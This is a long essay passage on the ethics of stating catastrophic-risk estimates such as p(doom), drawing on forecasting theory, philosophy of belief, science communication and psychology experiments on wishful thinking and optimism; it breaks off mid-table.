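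A self-defeating forecast can still be honest. Suppose an engineer works out that the risk is 40% if nobody responds, and publishes that figure as the no-response risk. People believe it and bring the risk down to 16%. Her forecast was truthful because it described the risk without their efforts.

If she then revised her figure to 16%, people would relax and the risk would climb back to about 30%. Publishing 30% would bring it down to about 22%, and publishing 22% would send it up to about 27%. The swings would keep shrinking, and the risk would settle at 25%. A forecaster who doesn't know R could therefore find the self-consistent estimate by trial and error if she could measure the risk after each announcement, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

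### Credences that change the odds

A belief can change its own chance of being true even if no one publishes it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described two such cases in 2013. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is less likely to promote her the more confident she seems, and she is bad at hiding her confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

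Alice's credence matches her chance only at 50%. If her credence is 20%, her chance is 80%. Once she notices this and raises her credence to 80%, her chance drops to 20%. Unlike the engineer's figures, Alice's never settle, because each one-point change in her credence moves her chance a full point in the opposite direction.

Bob's chance of success equals his credence in it, so every credence from 0% to 100% is self-consistent. If he talks himself into 95% because he wants to survive, his chance really is 95%, and his belief is correct even though he chose it for its effect. He can't use evidence to choose a credence, since whichever he adopts will be correct. Preferring the most accurate belief doesn't settle the choice either, because he would be exactly right whether he was certain of success or certain of falling.

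Leap is the best case for motivational belief, but it depends on the risk changing by one point for every point of belief. In the despair case above, the risk changes by only six points for every ten points of belief. People who persuade themselves that the risk is 10% do reduce it, but only to 16%, so their belief is false. Belief matches the risk only at 25%, so they cannot have both a lower risk and an accurate belief about it.

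### Acting with the crowd or against it

Palacio-Vera explains the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions by how people respond to what they expect others to do. People he calls "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect from the crowd. A driver choosing between two roads is a hermit, because a road that everyone else avoids will be clear. "Trackers" do what they expect the crowd to do, like depositors who leave their money in a bank only if they think others will. When people decide whether to help protect something everyone shares, a hermit helps if it seems to be in danger, and a tracker helps if others are helping.

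The forecasts in his model predict what share of people will cooperate. In each round, people correct their expectations by some fraction of the error. If everyone is a hermit and corrects the whole error each time, cooperation swings up and down forever, much like Alice's credence. If hermits correct only part of it, the swings die away. With equal numbers of hermits and trackers, cooperation settles after a single round. Once there are enough hermits for it to settle, the level depends on what people gain or lose by cooperating, not on the forecast. A forecaster who knows that level can announce it and eventually be right, even if few people believed the announcement at first.

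A crowd made up only of trackers has no such resting point, because any forecast that everyone fully believes will come true. If people only partly believe it, the forecast fails. Palacio-Vera gives the example of a forecaster who announces that 7/8 of people will cooperate, knowing that the true share will be half of whatever figure they announce. The forecaster correctly expects 7/16, so the stated estimate is twice what the forecaster believes.

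A warning that hardly anyone is working on a danger will therefore attract hermits, who see a gap they could fill, and discourage trackers, who see a reason not to bother. AI companies that say they can't slow down because their rivals won't are behaving like trackers, so a confident public forecast that nobody will slow down could help make itself true.

Palacio-Vera acknowledges the model's limits. It assumes, for instance, that cooperation does some good however few people cooperate, which is doubtful for something like a treaty. It also assumes that people learn from past errors. Drivers can do that because they choose a road every morning, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that ended humanity.

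### When listeners discount the figure

The two worked cases assumed that listeners take the figure at face value. Suppose instead that in the case where alarm spurs effort, they halve every figure they hear. They take a candid 25% to mean 12.5% and make less effort, and the risk ends up at 32.5%. With a trusting audience the forecast would have been exactly right. With this one, the self-consistent estimate is about 31%, which listeners hear as about 15%. (Where alarm breeds despair, the same discount is a help, because it leaves the risk at 17.5%.)

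A speaker who wants these listeners to believe 25% has to say 50%. The speaker could defend this as translation, since the listeners end up believing 25% and the risk really is 25%. But the doubling makes the listeners' habit of halving look justified. If they come to suspect even more exaggeration and divide by four, the speaker has to say 100% to get 25% across, and can't go any higher. If a candid speaker then says 25%, the listeners believe about 6%, and the risk stays at about 36%.

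In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter described deferring "at a discount" to people who know a great deal about AI and give high estimates. The commenter found their arguments persuasive but marked everything down for fear of bias in their community, and ended up near 5%. The commenter acknowledged that this practice probably gives those people a reason to state more and more extreme figures. Another participant agreed that the incentive could exist but didn't see it playing out. The exchange contains no evidence that anyone has inflated a figure in response to such discounting.

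Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty for making it and isn't bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Suppose the speaker knows the true risk, the listener thinks every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the speaker wants the listener to believe a figure five points above the truth. If the listener trusted exact numbers, the speaker would add five points. The listener would learn to subtract five, the speaker would then add ten, and so on, until the listener could learn nothing from the exact number.

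In this example, the speaker can still credibly convey a rough category: at best, whether the risk is below about 13%, between 13% and 47%, or above 47%. The speaker has no reason to claim a higher category than the true one, because the listener would then overestimate the risk by more than the speaker wants. A speaker who wants to add ten points can at best convey whether the risk is above or below 30%. A speaker who wants to add 25 points or more can't credibly convey anything about the risk, so the listener should ignore the estimate.

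Once listeners know that a speaker wants to raise alarm, even modestly and with good intentions, a precise percentage from that speaker can lose most of its information. Honest speakers' estimates lose information too if listeners can't tell those speakers from the rest. Honest speakers can make their words more credible by accepting a loss that an exaggerator would avoid, as Jacob Coxon may have done when he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, or by letting others score their forecasts of nearer events.

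### The prophet's paradox

Listeners may also start to discount a speaker because an earlier warning worked. Levmore recalls the biblical story of Jonah, who prophesied the destruction of Nineveh. Its people repented and the city survived, so the prophecy proved false. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok makes the general point that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterward. One critic of his work had dismissed the 1980s alarm over the ozone layer and skin cancer as overblown. Tabarrok replied that governments had helped prevent the disaster by agreeing in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible.

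A speaker can lose credibility when a warning prompts people to reduce the risk. Suppose the speaker says 50%, people respond, and the risk falls to 10%, so that nothing will probably happen. A listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the speaker is right and that there is no danger at all. If the listener forgets about the response, a quiet outcome had a 50% chance if the speaker was right and a 100% chance if there was no danger, so by Bayes' rule the listener's trust in the speaker should fall from 50% to 33%. A listener who remembers the response gives a quiet outcome a 90% chance if the speaker was right, and trust falls only to 47%. Most of the lost trust therefore comes from forgetting the response. Exaggeration makes this loss larger. If the speaker had said 25%, the forgetful listener's trust would have fallen only to 43%.

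Tabarrok thinks the paradox discourages governments from preventing disasters, since politicians earn rewards for dealing with emergencies but not for avoiding them. The UK's COVID inquiry found that planners had focused on handling the effects of a disease, not on preventing its spread. Election results also provide some evidence. Econlib reports that the economist Andrew Healy compared them with disaster spending and found that American voters reward spending on relief but not on prevention. Politicians spend about fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention. In Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok lists remedies meant to work within these incentives, such as monitoring wastewater for disease and developing libraries of vaccines in advance.

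Levmore finds the paradox plausible and ingenious but doubts that it regularly leads to too little precaution. If politicians and voters take too little precaution only because they have short time horizons, the paradox adds nothing to the explanation. Healy's finding is open to this objection, since voters might fail to reward prevention because they never notice it, rather than because they have lost faith in whoever gave a warning. Levmore also points out that politicians have a strong reason to prepare, since a disaster for which nobody prepared can end their careers.

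Some people who issue warnings escape blame. A student whose teacher frightened them into studying more may pass the exam and thank the teacher, because the extra studying was worth doing anyway. A politician who warns of a foreign attack and builds up the army may provoke the other country into arming, and will then look wise. Such successes lead to too much precaution, and Levmore sees no way to tell in general whether too much or too little is more common.

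A prophet can also avoid the paradox by making the prediction conditional. Levmore's teacher could say that the student will probably fail without more study and is far more likely to pass after 50 hours of it. Passing the exam would not refute this prediction, which gives both the risk with no response and the risk after a full response. Levmore suspects, however, that an unconditional prediction of doom does more to make people act. If he is right, a speaker who wants to motivate people has a reason to leave the condition out, even though including it would better protect the speaker's credibility.

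Levmore would want to test a forecaster's skill on predictions that nobody hears, or on predictions of natural events that nobody can influence. But a prediction that nobody hears is useless as a warning. The next best check is to compare places that took precautions with similar places that didn't, as people later did for the Y2K computer bug. This comparison is impossible for a danger that would strike every country at once.

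## Whether a good effect can justify a figure

Someone who knows that a prediction can change its own outcome may be tempted to choose the prediction for its effect. This raises two moral questions that are easily confused: whether you may believe something because believing it helps, and whether you may tell others a figure because saying it helps. Only the second applies to a frightened scientist who gives the public an optimistic figure she doesn't believe. If she has instead talked herself into optimism and reports it truthfully, only the first applies.

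### Believing what it helps to believe

*The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the English mathematician William Clifford, describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. The owner suspects that it is unsafe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has weathered many storms, trusts in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that it is sound. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths. He says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had crossed safely, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

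One objection is that the owner was at fault for letting the ship sail without an inspection, whatever he believed. Clifford answers that the belief and the failure to inspect are hard to separate, because a man who already believes his ship is sound, or wants to believe it, can't investigate it fairly. He adds that people who believe whatever comforts them encourage their neighbors to deceive them. He concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

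The American philosopher William James replied with a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. The climber has never tried one like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he trusts himself, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across. If he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to go beyond the evidence, he hesitates until he is exhausted, then jumps in despair and falls. James concluded that the wise man in this position believes what he wants to be true, because his belief helps to make it true. (Greaves's Leap is a more exact version of the same case.)

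James didn't mean this to excuse the shipowner. He said that wishes should play no part in beliefs about the stars or the past, because those facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, and the state of a ship's timbers is a fact of that kind. The owner's confidence made the voyage more dangerous by leading him to skip the overhaul. He also risked the emigrants' lives, while the climber risks his own.

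A belief about a global risk falls between these cases, but much nearer to the ship. James used M for the world apart from the thinker's own reaction, and x for that reaction and its results. For the climber, the outcome depends entirely on x. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% risk of catastrophe from AI, and a researcher persuades herself that it is 5% so that she can bear to keep working. If her best efforts could lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it is still at least 19.99%, and her belief is almost 15 points too low. If the head of a large company held the same belief and could lower the risk by a whole point, the belief would still be 14 points too low.

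James expected the objection that x, one person's contribution, is tiny. He answered that small things can change large ones, as adding "not" to a long sentence reverses its meaning. That is true, and someone may turn out to have cast the deciding vote on a treaty. But a small chance of being that person is a reason to make an effort, which a person can do while believing the probability is 20%.

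In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Gregory Antill (2016) defends a version of James's view for a narrower set of cases. He calls a belief self-fulfilling only if holding it is enough to make it true. A patient's confidence doesn't qualify if it merely improves her chances, unless she is already well enough for it to make the difference. When a belief does qualify, Antill thinks people should believe whatever would be best if true, since they are then deciding how things will be rather than finding out. Almost nobody's private belief about human extinction comes close to meeting this condition.

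The fact that a belief will turn out accurate doesn't justify it either. Chad Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, describes a student, Sony, facing a course with unpleasant preparatory work. Sony will do the work unless he becomes too pessimistic, and his history suggests a 50% chance of that, so the evidence supports a 50% credence that he will do badly. Marxen grades credences by the square of their distance from the truth, so a 50% credence gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. If Sony instead becomes certain that he will do badly, he will almost surely skip the work and do badly, so his expected penalty is close to zero and his despair is more accurate than the credence the evidence supports. Marxen uses the case against theories on which rational credences are those that can be expected to be most accurate. It is also awkward for anyone who defends hopeful beliefs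 on the ground that they come true, because hopeless beliefs can come true just as well.

### Acting as if success is likely

Clifford himself thought that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman later developed the idea of acceptance, an attitude that makes this easier. To accept a proposition is to use it as a premise in planning and action, whether or not one believes it. Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who believes her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while trying the case, though she needn't accept it at brunch with her friends.

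Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one setting and not in another, and that this acceptance is more than pretense. People can choose to accept something for practical reasons, whereas belief aims at truth, doesn't change with the setting, and normally isn't a choice. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% could accept, at work, that her project will succeed, and plan next year's experiments on that premise without reconsidering it every day. She would still write 40% if a survey asked for her estimate.

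This seems to provide most of what a motivational belief was supposed to provide, without any loss of accuracy. But acceptance may not deliver the same benefit. Believing she will win might make an athlete run better, and it isn't obvious that merely planning on winning would help as much. Soter suggests that acceptance works somewhat like controlling an emotion, in that the person keeps the belief but blocks its usual effects on reasoning and action. She draws on research into emotion regulation to argue that people have the mental capacity to do this. Even so, James's climber might accept that he will get across and still find his knees shaking.

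Acceptance can also spread beyond the setting that justified it. Engineers may sensibly assume that their safety method will work while they are building it. If they still assume this when planning what to do if it fails, they make the same mistake as Clifford's shipowner. The lawyer has a judge and an opponent to prevent this, but the engineers may have no such check.

Berislav Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, rejects the view that serious decisions and promises rest on acceptance rather than belief. Suppose you expect that your friend Caitlin can't come to dinner, but you accept for planning purposes that she will, so you set a place and cook enough for her. You still couldn't sincerely promise your son, who adores her, that she will be there. Marušić infers that a sincere promise requires belief.

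Marušić himself takes the bolder view that someone who decides to quit smoking should believe she will succeed, even if she knows that ex-smokers often need eight to ten attempts and has no reason to think she is an exception. Whether she smokes is up to her, so she settles the question by deciding, as long as her decision is reasonable. Her doctor, who can only predict, should still think she will probably fail. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with 3:16, Marušić says that what we do is still up to us when we are tempted, whereas doing the impossible never was.

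A practical worry about this is that a smoker who is sure of herself may not bother to stay away from the friends she smokes with, while one who keeps the failure rate in mind has good reason to. But the limit Marušić himself sets matters more here. On his account, something is up to a person only if the one way to fail is to stop trying. A researcher could work on AI safety all her life without giving up, and the catastrophe could still happen. She may be entitled to believe, against the usual odds, that she will stick with the work for ten years, but on whether humanity will survive, she is in the doctor's position. Even if all the AI companies resolved together to be careful, each would still have to predict whether the others would keep their word.

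### Warning beyond the evidence

The case for exaggerating a risk estimate is stronger when the estimate is public, because a speaker can influence far more effort than a private believer can. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, without counting later generations. If saying 50% rather than 20% would achieve that, a rule against saying it can seem overly scrupulous.

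Several philosophers of catastrophe also argue that people don't take in accurate warnings. Günther Anders, a German-born campaigner against nuclear weapons, thought that people had become able to make things whose effects they couldn't imagine. He defended exaggeration as a way to show what people would otherwise overlook, much as a microscope enlarges what the eye misses. He said that he and his fellow prophets of doom made their predictions only in order to be wrong. In his retelling of the Flood, Noah is tired of giving warnings that people ignore. He dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is grieving for the people who will die tomorrow, including them. That evening a carpenter and a roofer come to help build the ark so that his story may become false.

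Anders's Noah speaks of a future disaster as if it had already happened, for effect, so Anders comes closest of the writers discussed here to endorsing overstatement. But he enlarged people's picture of the danger. He didn't suggest telling people a risk was 90% while privately believing it was 30%, and he seems to have thought the nuclear danger was as grave as he made it sound.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who later retold Anders's parable, set out what he calls enlightened catastrophism in a 2002 book. Dupuy thinks people fail to prevent disasters mainly because they know one may be coming but don't believe it. His remedy is to treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future and plan backward from it. But if this works, the disaster doesn't happen and so was never part of the future, which means the forecast isn't self-consistent in the sense used earlier. Dupuy's solution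 is to keep a small chance that the disaster happens by accident despite everyone's efforts, so that it remains real enough to fear.

People can adopt this way of thinking knowingly, so it doesn't require anyone to give a false probability. But it would be easy to abuse. A speaker who used only the first half, and announced that catastrophe was certain, would be misstating the risk and could claim a distinguished philosopher's support for it.

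Defenders of alarm can easily misread Hans Jonas. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he held that where humanity's survival is at stake, people should heed the prophecy of doom more than the prophecy of bliss. This is a rule for making decisions, and following it doesn't require changing the probability estimate. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100. If the honest estimate of the probability is 5%, the expected loss is $5, so the precaution is worthwhile without exaggeration. Jonas would go further, because he held that no one may gamble with humanity's existence. A listener who agreed with him would act on 5% as readily as on 50%, so exaggeration is useful only for listeners who weigh the stakes differently.

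Jonas did not always favor candor, however. Elsewhere in the book, he asks how a government might get people to accept a much more austere life. He entertains Plato's "noble lie" and allows that a useful falsehood may be needed if the truth is too hard to bear. The passage is about political myths and contains no figures, but it would support a defense of motivational estimates better than his famous rule does.

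In his 1999 essay *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, the science fiction writer David Brin suggests that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped prevent the future it describes by making millions of readers determined to resist Big Brother. He credits Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and films about accidental nuclear war with similar effects. He claims only that these works may have helped, and it is hard to say how much. Brin says that he is more interested in possibilities than in likelihoods, and a novel gives no probability to misstate. The rest of the essay argues against managing what people hear. Brin thinks that societies avoid ruin because open criticism catches the mistakes that leaders hide from themselves. Critics would struggle to catch those mistakes if the people giving the warnings had adjusted the numbers.

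### The duty of optimism

The best-known defense of deliberate optimism comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who called optimism a duty because the future is open and depends partly on what people do. People who treat a forecast of doom as settled excuse themselves from trying to prevent it, and their inaction could help bring it about. He concluded that we have a duty "not to prophesy evil" but to fight for a better world.

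Popper's views do not support stating a low number to raise morale. He objected to prophecies about the course of history whether they ended well or badly, and a false estimate of 2% is still a prophecy. His optimism is closer to acceptance, a decision to work on the premise that things can go well. He did not object to conditional predictions, which he thought science makes all the time, so a follower of his could say that a danger carries a 30% risk if nobody does more and 6% if everyone does, which is both encouraging and accurate. Musk's preference for being an optimist and wrong goes well beyond what Popper asked for.

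### Effective or honest

The Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider faced this problem in his work, and opponents have quoted his description of it against him ever since. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reproduces a widely circulated, shortened version, in which he says that scientists need media coverage and so have to offer "scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics quotes that line alone, interprets it as advice to distort the science for political ends, and objects that scientists have a duty to tell the public the true state of the science, whatever its political implications.

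Schneider's full statement to *Discover* magazine in 1989 began with the scientist's obligation to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. He then said that scientists, like most people, would also like the world to be a better place, and described what they have to do to get publicity. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and finished, "I hope that means being both."

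With that last sentence restored, he is describing a temptation he hopes to resist. His critics have a point about the word "balance", which implies that a scientist might give up a little honesty if the effect were good enough. He later gave better advice, recommending metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer and more careful documents for anyone who wanted the details.

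The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, goes further than Schneider and denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, open or honest. Carrie Figdor's *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) sets out his reasons before disputing them. Sincerity, in his sense, means saying in public what you believe in private. A spokesperson for a climate panel may properly announce the panel's consensus while doubting it. A scientist may do wrong by announcing a sincere belief based on unreviewed data. In both cases listeners need to know whether the claim has met scientific standards, not whether the speaker believes it.

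John's argument against full honesty about uncertainty is more radical. Policymakers want clear answers and may take a hedged estimate as a sign of incompetence. A falsely precise figure might then lead them to beliefs that are broadly true and good for them to hold, rather than mislead them.

The argument about sincerity is convincing for institutions, but it doesn't apply well to p(doom). When an interviewer asks Hinton for his figure, there is no agreed scientific estimate for him to pass on. The interviewer is asking what he thinks, so an insincere answer would have no value. A company that published an official risk estimate would be more like John's panel, and its press officer could read the estimate out without believing it. Even then, the company would have to base the number on its assessment of the danger, not on the effect it hoped to have on the audience.

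John seems to want such a limit too, since he proposes that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking". This seems to mean asserting something because one would like people to believe it. His own example of false precision comes close to breaking this rule. Saying "3 degrees" when the evidence supports 2 to 4 hides the uncertainty but stays within the evidence. Saying "8 degrees" to frighten people into action would be wishful speaking, and so would most motivational estimates.

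Figdor replies that John imagines a listener who can hear from only one expert, while real audiences choose among scientific bodies, news outlets, companies and campaigners, all competing to be believed. A listener will learn from scientists only if she ranks them above the others, and Figdor argues that sincerity, transparency and honesty remain virtues in that setting. She also argues that science journalists already work by these norms, which is weaker support because a profession can have the wrong norms. Her point about competition applies strongly to AI, where a listener who distrusts the people warning her can easily find someone who says the risk is zero.

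### What the audience loses

People use risk figures to choose between programs and measures, as well as to decide whether to worry. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. One would halve a 10% risk from a pandemic, the other would halve a 6% risk from AI, and the two dangers would do equal harm. The pandemic program would remove five percentage points of risk and the AI program three. If campaigners have persuaded the government that the AI risk is 20%, the AI program appears to remove ten, so the government chooses it and removes two points less risk than it could have. The size of a risk also affects which measures make sense, since a 5% risk might justify inspecting an activity, while a 50% risk would justify stopping it.

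A defender can reply that the comparison was already unfair because everyone neglects a danger that has no precedent, and that the exaggeration only corrects for this neglect. This could be right for a single listener whose neglect the speaker can measure. But a published figure reaches everyone, including careful officials who will enter it in a spreadsheet unchanged. The pandemic campaigners can also use this argument to justify exaggerating, and if they do, the money goes to whichever group is more willing to exaggerate.

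The second objection, that exaggeration reduces trust, is weaker than it sounds, because a speaker who shades a figure and never gets caught may lose no trust at all. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect that someone is withholding information "for their own good". *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so an institution that cares only about being trusted would do best to hide its failures. The paper treats this as a problem to be solved by teaching the public that science is fallible. The two papers' claims are compatible, because concealment lowers trust only if people suspect it.

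So the objection has to rest on the chance of being caught, which is fairly high for motivational estimates. Many people are tempted to give them at the same time, colleagues hear the speakers' private estimates, and anyone who openly defends the practice reveals it. A speaker can't say "I'm telling you 50% so that you'll work harder" and still get the effect. Some utilitarians, notably Henry Sidgwick, have accepted that an act might be right only if it stays secret. Clifford would answer that the practice does harm even if nobody discovers it, because people who get used to saying whatever is useful lose the habit of checking what is true. Joshua Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the idea that experts may lie or conceal things to keep the public's trust.

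The remaining objection is that the speaker makes a choice that belongs to the audience. Alfred Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a survey published in 1961 in which about 90% of doctors said they would not tell patients of a cancer diagnosis. Their reasons included a sense that treatment was futile and a fear, without good evidence, that patients might kill themselves. Moore concludes that experts' distrust of the public matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts, which people worry about a great deal. The doctors meant well, but they denied their patients the chance to decide how to spend the time they had left. Someone who understates the risk from AI to prevent despair does much the same to people who might otherwise have chosen a different career or voted differently.

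Deciding for others isn't always wrong. An athlete may ask her coach to tell her she can win, whatever he thinks. A lifeguard who shouts "You'll drown!" at swimmers when the real chance is one in twenty has no time to explain, asks very little of them, and will probably be thanked. These justifications don't apply to a false figure about AI. The public hasn't asked for encouragement, there is time to explain, and the proposed measures are disputed and could cost a great deal. Some listeners would reject those measures if they knew the speaker's real credence, and the exaggeration can achieve its purpose only by persuading them.

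None of this refutes the view that eight million expected lives outweigh a lie. But if a false estimate of 50% makes people give up, and so raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the same arithmetic gives an expected loss of eight million lives. A speaker who justifies a lie by its consequences therefore needs good evidence that alarm will make their audience work harder.

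## What experiments show about motive, belief and effort

The best test of whether a false risk figure makes people work harder would be to give similar groups different figures for the same danger and measure what each group does about it. Psychologists and economists have mostly asked narrower questions: whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, whether a hopeful or frightening estimate makes people try harder or do better, and whether people who argue for a position come to believe it. Most of their experiments involve small personal tasks, such as drawing a card or taking a math test.

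### Wanting and expecting

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. This pattern suggests wishful thinking, though some people may have backed a candidate because they expected him to win. To show that a motive affects estimates, researchers have to create the motive themselves and see whether the estimates change.

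Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed a large body of such research and proposed an explanation of how motives bias beliefs. People who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that the search is one-sided, and they accept the conclusion only if they find enough support. A student who wants to believe she will do well academically may recall more of her successes than her failures and come up with a theory about why her personality suits her to study. If the arguments against this belief are strong, she will often have to give it up.

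On this account, motives influence belief most when the evidence can be read in many ways, as it can for the probability of extinction from AI. Informed people have put that probability below 0.1% and above 90%, so someone who wants to believe a particular figure can usually find a respectable argument for it.

Kunda also found good evidence that people reason more carefully when they want to be accurate. In several experiments, people relied less on first impressions if they knew, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Learning this afterward did not have that effect. So asking a researcher to defend a p(doom) in public may come too late to improve the thinking behind it.

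In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) looked at the narrower question of whether wanting something makes people expect it when they have no control over it. They found only 17 reports of experiments that tested this, mostly with games of chance. In a 1951 experiment, children drew from packs of cards, knowing what share of each pack were picture cards. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none expected to if it would lose them a point. A 1953 experiment with undergraduates found a similar but much weaker effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected to draw the marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

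These were yes-or-no predictions. Pooling 12 samples with 841 adults, Krizan and Windschitl found that wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If half of a group would predict a card they didn't want, about 69% would predict the same card if they wanted it. The result was quite different when researchers asked how likely the outcome was or how confident people felt. Across nine samples with 286 people, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. (By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same scale applies to the effects below.)

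Someone can call "heads" because heads would pay, while still thinking the chance is 50%. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five further experiments that supported this explanation, which it calls biased guessing.

The null result for card draws is somewhat reassuring, because a p(doom) is also a stated probability. But a player who can count the cards has little room to construct the kind of justification Kunda describes. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain wishful thinking when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong, and few people expect an extinction forecast to be tested that soon. In five samples that used more natural events than card draws, they found that people's wishes had a small effect on likelihood judgments (0.20).

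*Not by desire alone*, a paper on how wishful thinking arises, reports that new demonstrations of the bias have eased the doubts Krizan and Windschitl raised. One set of experiments, with over 1,700 participants, is especially relevant because it used unpleasant outcomes. The economist Joël van der Weele, the neuroeconomist Jan Engelmann and their colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring a mild electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were worse at recognizing these patterns and tended to see more welcome ones instead, according to *Research Explores Why We Tend To Employ Wishful Thinking*. Engelmann told Neuroscience News that earlier studies had mainly looked at positive outcomes such as winning a lottery, which may be why many of them found no wishful thinking. The bias was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous, as one would expect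 from Kunda's account.

Regular feedback may not correct people's overoptimism about the results they want. Researchers asked hundreds of American football fans to predict each game of the 2008 season a week ahead, so the fans could compare their predictions with the results all season. Scientific American's *The Downside of Hope* reports that the fans always gave their favorite teams an above-average chance, however badly those teams were playing. The fans had chosen their own teams, so this is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would be.

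Motives can also make estimates more pessimistic. *Is Optimism Always Best?*, a research review, finds that people tend to drop their optimism when an outcome is important, when they can't control it, when they can easily imagine it going badly, or when they will soon learn the result. Lowering their hopes makes a setback easier to bear. Extinction from AI meets the first two conditions for almost everyone and the third for anyone who has read much about it, though few people expect to learn the result soon. Fear of AI therefore doesn't necessarily make people underestimate the risk.

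Ying Zhang and Ayelet Fishbach (2010), in *Counteracting Obstacles with Optimistic Predictions*, tested whether people make more optimistic predictions because they need the encouragement. In five studies, participants who expected larger obstacles to their goals predicted better performance, more time spent on the goal and lower risks to their health than participants who expected smaller ones. On the evidence alone, a larger obstacle should make people less hopeful. Zhang and Fishbach interpret the result as self-control, in which people raise their predictions to keep themselves from slackening. But participants could influence the things they were predicting, so a participant who planned to work harder because of an obstacle had an honest reason to predict more hours of work.

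### Optimism as advice

People also recommend optimism to others. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) gave 383 participants short stories about someone making an investment, applying for an academic award, having surgery or hosting a dinner party. A third of the participants said what kind of prediction it would be best for this person to make, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). The average answer was 1.12, a large effect of 0.93 standard deviations. Nearly twice as many answers were "moderately optimistic" as "accurate". The other participants described how optimistic people's predictions actually are, and their average was 0.82. Participants apparently thought that people are already optimistic and should be more so.

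The result has held up in two direct replications, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. Miller et al. (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, pointed out that "be optimistic" might just mean "look on the bright side". In their first study, they gave 331 students similar stories, in which the main character had little or no control over the outcome. Half the students answered the original question and again recommended optimism, by 0.37 on a scale from −2 to +2. The other half said whether the character should overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of success, and on average recommended a slight underestimate, of 0.23. Across all three studies, with 663 students, participants generally favored being, feeling and thinking optimistic, but did not favor getting the probability wrong.

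In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015), Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore told 80 people that a character had, say, a 65% chance of success, and asked what the character should believe the chance was. When the character needed motivation to work hard, participants recommended a belief about 8 percentage points too high. When the character had important decisions to make based on the chance of success, they recommended a belief less than 2 points too high, which was statistically indistinguishable from the truth. The pattern was the same among 83 more people who supplied their own estimates of the true chance.

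Like the character with decisions to make, most people who hear a p(doom) must decide things such as whether to support regulation or which career to choose. So even by the ordinary person's standards, they should get an accurate figure. Encouragement is easier to justify for a researcher who has already committed to safety work and only has to keep going.

### What optimism achieves

Tenney and colleagues then tested whether optimism has the effects people expect. They asked 102 people to guess the ages of strangers in photographs and, after a practice round, told each to expect to get either 70% or 30% of the real test right. The researchers chose the figure at random rather than from evidence, which makes these experiments an unusually close match for a motivational estimate. Participants discounted the figure but did not ignore it. Those told 70% expected to get about 66%, and those told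 30% expected about 44%.

The optimistic group got 42.7% of the answers right and the pessimistic group 39.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another 48 people, who had money riding on their accuracy, had predicted scores of about 61% and 47%. The researchers repeated the experiment with a math test, where effort ought to matter more, and with students who took the test in person:

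| Task | High expectations: actual score | Low expectations: actual score | Gap outsiders predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 14 points |
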